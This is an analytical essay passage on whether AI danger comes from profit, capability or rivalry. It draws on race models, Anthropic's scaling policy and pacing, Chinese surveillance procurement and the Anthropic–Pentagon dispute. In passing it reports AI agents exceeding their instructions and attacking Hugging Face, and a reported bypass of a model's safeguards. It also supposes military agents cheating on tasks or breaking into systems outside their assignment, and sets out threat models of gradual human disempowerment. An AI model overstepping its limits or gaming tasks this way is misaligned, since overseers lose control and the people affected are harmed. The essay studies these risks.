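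But the profit motive also spreads access. Companies earn money by selling access to their models, and high earnings attract competitors. In one dataset of the most expensive models, Forethought counted four groups of developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Forethought still expects the number at the frontier to shrink, partly because governments might merge projects for security. A single project that didn't have to compete for customers would have less reason to share its best systems. Removing the profit motive could therefore make exclusive access more likely, unless the new owner had a duty to share.

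### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to keep them running. If AI takes over the work, this need disappears, and the institutions may drift away from what people want, even if nobody plots this and every AI system does what its user asks.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People earn money by producing things and then spend it, and companies decide what to produce next based on that spending. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence over what companies produce. Companies might increasingly serve other companies' machines, and might bid up the price of land and energy until people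 struggled to afford them.

The warning signs could come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early stages of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judged by their pay would therefore think for years that nothing was wrong.

Labour's share of income has long been stable, even through electrification and the spread of computers, which is evidence against expecting it to collapse soon. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI may be able to do the new tasks too. Their argument is plausible, but historical evidence can't confirm it.

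Their argument about states has more historical support. Governments that needed healthy soldiers, skilled workers and willing taxpayers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could resemble a rentier state. Norway is a healthy democracy with a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its citizens still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A fully automated state would not need its citizens to do any of these things.

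The argument about culture is the most speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose them, which limited the damage it could do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such an ideology going by themselves. Their main example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from the posts, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train or instruct their models to avoid it. Commercial interest helped contain the problem here, but companion apps show that it can also favour a harmful personality if customers like it.

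One objection is that human owners would still receive the profits and give the orders, so a few people would have gained power but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push owners to delegate, because an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose to one who didn't. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. This comparison only partly supports the profit explanation, since it suggests that even capitalists may lose control of what capitalism produces.

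### Whether the owner matters

People who favour the profit explanation can reply that accumulating capital decides who gets close enough to take power. This is largely true of company chiefs, who control the strongest AI systems because their companies attracted enough capital to build them. Presidents and generals, however, rise through elections, parties or promotion. If the profit motive disappeared, company chiefs able to attempt a coup might become rarer while presidents and generals remained. Those who remained might become more dangerous if the state took over the companies' laboratories.

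A better reply is that the profit motive speeds up the replacement of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself attributes much of the economic change to market pressure. Firms that keep close human supervision lose ground to firms that don't, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Companies can also use their profits to lobby against restrictions. A society without these pressures would probably automate more slowly and might keep people in some jobs to preserve their influence.

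But states have their own reasons to automate. They fear falling behind rival armies, they want cheaper administration, and they like officials who don't take bribes or build independent power bases. The last reason could be stronger than any a company has. A company usually replaces a worker when a machine does the job better or more cheaply, but a ruler who fears his own officers might prefer obedient machines even if they cost more and fought worse.

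The capability explanation is therefore right that any kind of owner could take power with obedient AI, but this doesn't make all owners equally dangerous. There is good historical evidence that people have restrained rulers by refusing to obey them, and some evidence that governments listen less to citizens they don't need. No army has yet replaced enough soldiers with AI to test what happens when that restraint is gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly adds that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain why the available means of correcting it would fail. These include courts, boards and rival developers, which may be present or absent whether or not the owner seeks profit.

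Forethought's proposals mostly try to preserve such checks. Several officials would have to approve large orders to military AI, armies would buy AI from more than one developer, and only human soldiers would be responsible for dealing with an uprising at home. None of these measures depends on whether the developer makes a profit. The number of people whose consent a leader needs matters more than whether the leader is a president or a chief executive.

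Spreading control more widely would make a coup harder, but it wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment and could speed it up. A single ruler with no rivals could keep people in charge of slow decisions if he wanted to, but competition could prevent a hundred owners from doing so even if they all wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues think that national restrictions would mostly delay disempowerment, because a country that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that didn't.

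## How rivalry produces risk among firms and among states

Rivals can stop each other from slowing down even when all of them would like to. People who favour the profit explanation usually count this in its favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf calls the technology companies' race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute.

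Rivalry can exist without a profit motive, as it does between two hostile armies, and a monopolist can seek profit without a rival. Rivalry may therefore be a third cause of the danger, alongside the profit motive and capability. A buyout might end the rivalry, leave it unchanged or move it from companies to governments.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

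A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

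s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of D/e, or with complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result for any number of teams, where D is the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at e = 1, 0.5 at e = 0.4 and 1 at e = 0.2. The risk of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent to zero, although the technology and the lead stay the same. These are the best cases. A follower that expects to lose gains nothing from precautions, because only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If it drops them all, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2 in all three cases to stay ahead.

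### More teams and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
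|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The risk is lowest in every case when teams don't know how skilled their rivals are. When teams know they are almost level, each can win by cutting its precautions slightly, so close races are the most dangerous. This complicates the case for AI companies being more open about their capabilities. Openness about precautions is different, because without it nobody can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

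The model also complicates the case against concentrated AI. Having fewer developers makes a reckless race less likely, but it also makes it easier for one of them to seize power.

### How much of the race is commercial

The model does not include money. Profit can create enmity, because a company that finishes second may lose its customers and investors. Profit can also reduce enmity, since a shareholder with equal stakes in both companies hardly cares which one wins. A researcher who distrusts a rival laboratory's values may feel strong enmity without owning any shares.

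Racing also lowers the racers' own returns. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and sets each company's expected payoff at the expected level of safety multiplied by 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n, where n is the number of companies. For two companies with e = 1 that know each other's skill, the expected safety in the table is 1/3, so each company's expected payoff is 1/6. If both took every precaution, it would be 1/2. Two companies that cared only about profit would therefore want a rule that bound them both.

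A more detailed model, by the economist Li Gan, separates the commercial prize from another cause of haste. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A company keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger over the whole period, by more than a certain hurdle. If a common rule sets one pace to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. For a company in a race it is

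Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With r = 0.25 per cent, N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 per cent.

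In the gap between racing and the common rule, the term with κ comes from the prize. The rest arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds for the industry. Removing the prize alone cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, while only making each company count all of its hazard cuts it to 33 per cent. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize's share falls to 44 per cent.

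Gan's model is the best quantitative support for blaming commercial competition, but its results depend heavily on its inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race for the prize. The prize could also be military supremacy instead of money, which would enter the formula in the same way, and separate public laboratories could still ignore the hazard they created for one another.

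### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how one company reasons about this problem. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

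Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

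Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it has matched their precautions.

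The first promise, that Anthropic will be as cautious as its lead allows, is close to a verbal statement of the rule s = D/e. But American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in an essay relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the condition will seldom hold. The second promise requires confidence in every competitor. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either condition applies.

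Anthropic's old promise to pause dangerous AI development was less firm than it looked. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

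None of this reasoning depends on revenue, and a charity that feared careless rivals could reach the same conclusion. But the conclusion also suits a company with investors, and Gan's model gives some reason to doubt it. When one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is only 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, but the risk still falls, whereas Anthropic feared that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

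The two sides disagree about how much a careful company benefits everyone else. Gan's model leaves out any safety research that such a company shares with competitors and any influence it has on the law. Anthropic could be right if those benefits are large and depend on staying at the frontier. If they are small, the company gave up a useful promise mainly to keep its place there.

### Slowing down alone

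By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down anyway. In September Amodei had called for pacing, which means improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Gan's model supports this reasoning, since in it delay helps only if researchers learn about safety in the meantime and otherwise prolongs the exposure to danger.

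Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from restricting output together, so a rule meant to protect customers from the profit motive can also obstruct a joint slowdown.

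In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps that would slow Anthropic somewhat. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also set a 14-day period during which any new model that advances the frontier can't help build future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants a law to require a period of 60 to 90 days.

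The gap between those periods gives a rough idea of how much rivalry shortens the wait a firm will accept. Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors had to wait too, though his proposal requires nothing of him until a legislature adopts it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 as well, after its agents had exceeded their instructions, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

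Companies that seek a profit can therefore stop for weeks, and investors don't necessarily punish them. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to be short, but the rise counts against the idea that market pressure rules out any restraint.

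Other companies showed less sign of slowing. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first appeal but before he announced the delay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the appeal but thought that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would prevent some misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

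Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that companies become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. There is some evidence for this. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match its commitment to outside evaluators. But a company can publish a framework or admit evaluators without slowing down much. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and so draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

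### Fear between states

A government that believes a rival could use advanced AI to dominate it has high enmity, whatever it thinks of profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the racing model, a state can accept such a risk without being extremely hostile. A state with enmity e gets 1 − e if its rival wins safely, so it would rather win itself at any risk of disaster below e. If its enmity is 0.3, it would accept a risk of 29 per cent.

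The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly to Amodei's first essay. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese complaint has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on sending it advanced chips. Such restrictions may lengthen the American lead but also increase enmity. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that when American companies combine safety with staying ahead of China, the Chinese government will suspect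 that every safety standard is a tool of exclusion. If restrictions raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI. At home, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, also sets no limit on speed, though it commits them to safety controls and audits. Under Gan's model, it therefore won't slow the race.

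Some researchers doubt that states have to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It disputes this argument, partly on the grounds that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

Suppose that two equally strong states can each race or hold back, and that only racing carries a risk of disaster, with probability d. Each state values winning at 1, its rival winning at 1 − e, and disaster at 0. If both hold back, each wins half the time and expects 1 − e/2. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so it expects 1 − d. It therefore gains by racing alone only if d is less than e/2. When d is greater, each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it gets (1 − d)(1 − e) by holding back and (1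 − d)(1 − e/2) by racing, so it races too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race can then both last, and which one happens depends largely on whether the states can check on each other.

The participants disagree about both quantities. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he considers d fairly low and e high. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The US congressman Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, wants to outlaw any AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His position makes most sense if d is high. If he is right about the danger, a ban could serve even a selfish state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to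 a moratorium.

### Who finds restraint harder

Alberto describes the industry as fearful and governments as fearless. The events of 2026 partly support him, because Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work while the American president refused to slow down. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and a chief executive risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes.

In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, although Anthropic considered the model ready for release. The Cairo Review also cites reports that the National Security Agency was using a related model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are accurate, the government was limiting the public's use of advanced AI while expanding its own.

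A government can bind all its domestic companies at once, but no authority can do that for the United States and China. This makes commercial rivalry easier to fix than rivalry between states, if the government wants to fix it.

The United States might have room to slow its AI companies down. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to six to 12 months, longer than the usual gap between American companies. A limit on the pace of domestic development could therefore allow a few months for safety work without letting China go ahead. No single company can safely slow down alone, because its nearest competitor is another American company.

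A longer lead helps less if the enmity is also greater. A company with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and so can a state with twice the lead and twice the enmity. Nobody has measured the enmity of either, but a shareholder can sell shares in the losing company and buy the winner's, while a government that fears conquest has no such option.

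## What state-run and state-directed AI shows

Governments can fear their own citizens as well as foreign rivals, and this fear gives them a reason other than profit to use AI. This makes them the obvious first case for the removal test. If the profit motive causes most of the harm, AI that a government buys to keep order should cause relatively little. China offers the best data because its finance ministry keeps a database of what every level of government buys.

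### Unrest and facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and 28,023 contracts these companies had with the police or other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

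They first found that police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

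Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause, such as a local economic boom. To address this, Beraja and colleagues isolated the part of the unrest that local weather predicted, accounting for whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. A thunderstorm can keep people from protesting, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The unrest predicted by weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

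It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the most troubled places buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places where the police already owned a lot of this technology and in places where they owned little. Their basic estimate is

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23a,

where a is the number of standard deviations by which the local police's stock of AI contracts exceeds the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69 in one that is a standard deviation above it, a reduction of a quarter. When police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was about half.

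The figure of a quarter is quite uncertain, with a margin of error from almost no reduction to nearly a half. The police also chose how much to buy, so the places that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. But AI contracts with public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the explanation that well-run local governments have both more technology and fewer protests. Censorship could distort the news reports, although the result was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

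Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect either. This gives the capability explanation some support, but only in the sense that a better tool does more for its owner. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Over time, that leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order.

### What the suppliers gained

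Beraja and colleagues followed software companies before and after their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest. Within two years, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. These included software for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. The companies wanted to make money, so this isn't a pure test of removing the profit motive.

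These companies hadn't produced more software than others before they won the contracts. The police contracts also led to more new software than contracts with other public bodies in the same troubled places. One reason may be that working for the police can give a company access to large government datasets, and what it learns from them can improve the products it sells to shops.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that China's regime and its AI industry strengthen each other. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or that the industry depends mainly on repression. Their evidence ends in 2020 and covers a single technology.

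The profit motive matters in this arrangement, but it doesn't explain who was targeted. The police bought more after protests, including protests caused partly by the weather, and companies' sales plans wouldn't explain that pattern. Profit better explains the quality of the tools and their spread. A police force that developed its own software would have little reason to sell it abroad, whereas a company with a finished product has good reason to look for more customers. Companies outside China have responded to the same incentive. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American technology companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state.

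### Xinjiang

*AI-tocracy* leaves contracts that provincial governments signed out of its main estimates. Such contracts make up almost 40 per cent of the security agencies' AI contracts in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The study is therefore a poor guide to Xinjiang, where surveillance has been harshest.

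*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines a phone app that connects Xinjiang's police and other officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and picks out people to investigate. Human Rights Watch had a copy of the app reverse-engineered and found that officials had to record details as small as the colour of a person's car. The platform flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else, used more electricity than normal or left their home area without permission. Officials then questioned these people, and the police sent some of them to detention camps.

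None of these rules requires advanced AI. A clerk with a list of meter readings could find the households that use too much electricity, though a computer can check a whole region every day. The rules became dangerous because officials could enter homes to collect the data and the police could detain people without trial. A subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor developed the app, so private profit had a smaller role here than in the facial recognition market, though state-owned companies also earn money from contracts.

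Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that public ownership doesn't make AI harmless. It also counts against the view that only highly capable AI can do grave harm. People who favour the profit explanation can accept this, since few of them claim that profit is the only source of oppression. But they can't promise that a state that took over a company's surveillance equipment would use it more gently.

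### Anthropic's two limits

China offers little evidence of what happens when a supplier objects to the state's plans, because its companies are in a poor position to object. Beraja and colleagues point out that even the country's most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection against the state. In the United States, a company did object in 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera, says this use reportedly included the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

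The two sides then fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). According to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, Anthropic said that AI models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, while the Pentagon said that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action.

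The Pentagon's argument deserves more sympathy than it usually gets from people who worry about concentrated AI. Voters can't remove Amodei as head of Anthropic the way they can remove a president. A company that can veto military operations has a kind of public power, and another company might use it for worse reasons. But the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses makes the law the only limit, and the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do. Software that can read and connect millions of records could make surveillance practical on a scale that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote the rules.

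The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. A few days later, on 27 February, he declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration. No American company had publicly received this label before. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

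### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that she found the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't given it proper notice or a chance to respond. She thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had wanted to force Anthropic to provide its technology, which made sense only if the technology was valuable, and officials were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

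Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She blocked orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but ruled for the government where the record showed no final decision, as at the Commerce Department.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which sided with the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two laws differ. The table compares the rulings.

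| Question | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference does the law cover? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What happened to the designation? | The judge permanently blocked it | It remains in force |

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model began refusing requests during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and thought it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant any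 harm. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

This reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. According to Mondaq, the majority also thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the military even if the company couldn't change a model after delivery. On that view, a refusal that a developer deliberately builds in counts as a defect. The ruling therefore gives companies that want military contracts a reason to remove such refusals, including refusals of illegal orders.

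Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties raised a similar concern in October. They warned that the decision could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also called the process a sham because Hegseth made his formal determination four days after announcing the result.

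Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not yet decided. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' military work, while Lin's order still blocks the broader measures.

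### One company refuses and another accepts

In the dispute, Anthropic gave up a large customer and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business to keep two limits that the government wanted to remove. Under a simple version of the profit explanation, we would expect the opposite, with the government restraining a reckless company. If the government had owned the company, Hegseth would probably have set the terms himself and nobody outside the government would have heard about them.

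Anthropic's motives may not have been purely ethical, since a reputation for restraint can attract employees and customers. The dispute evidently didn't ruin the company, whose shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on their first day of trading in November. But many things affect a share price, and the company couldn't have known in February how investors or the courts would respond.

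The limits were also fairly narrow. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* objects that the argument concerned only the surveillance of Americans, although armies can now collect data on people worldwide. It adds that OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024 and Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Privacy International thinks companies made such promises when they helped attract staff and investment, and abandoned them when they got in the way of growth. This is the strongest part of the profit explanation in this case, and OpenAI's quick deal fits it well.

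The speed of the deal shows that the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. By June, it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The speed doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted everything Anthropic had rejected, since that depends on the terms of OpenAI's contract.

Competition makes a supplier's refusal less effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies could each do a job and that each would independently refuse with probability 0.8. The government fails to find a supplier only if all five refuse, which happens 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If only one company could do the job, the government would fail 80 per cent of the time. Having many suppliers therefore has the opposite effect to dividing an order among many officers, which gives more people a chance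 to stop it. This is a problem for critics who want to break up the large AI companies, because concentration can make a company's refusal more effective.

The government would also have more reason to compel a sole supplier, as Hegseth's interest in the Defense Production Act suggests. And a refusal doesn't necessarily stop the military at once. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC's reporting that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, so the two sides may not agree on what their dispute was about.

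The dispute does show why it matters that someone outside the government can refuse its demands. Anthropic could refuse and then sue because it was a separate legal person with its own rights, which Lin relied on when she ruled against the government. A department of the same government would normally have neither the independence to refuse nor the right to sue. Public ownership might preserve some of this if a law protected the managers from ministers, but removing the profit motive would not create that protection by itself.

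### Control of the machines

We can learn much less from surveillance and military contracts about whether a state could keep a frontier system under control. Facial recognition software compares faces. It doesn't make plans and has no way to get more computing power or avoid being switched off, so a police force can run it for decades without learning anything about how an autonomous agent would behave.

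Claude is a more relevant case. The Pentagon feared that Claude would obey its developer's restrictions when commanders wanted something else, so the dispute was about who gives the orders rather than about a system escaping control.

One of the government's arguments was closer to the capability explanation. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That is largely true, but it applies to every supplier's models. Lin made the same point when she wrote that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, wouldn't solve the problem.

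The replacement also shows why military use is a poor test of whether the profit motive causes the danger. The Pentagon doesn't train these models from scratch, so it inherits whatever habits they picked up in a company's training. If a military agent cheated on a task or broke into a system outside its assignment, commercial training might be responsible, even though the user wasn't seeking profit.

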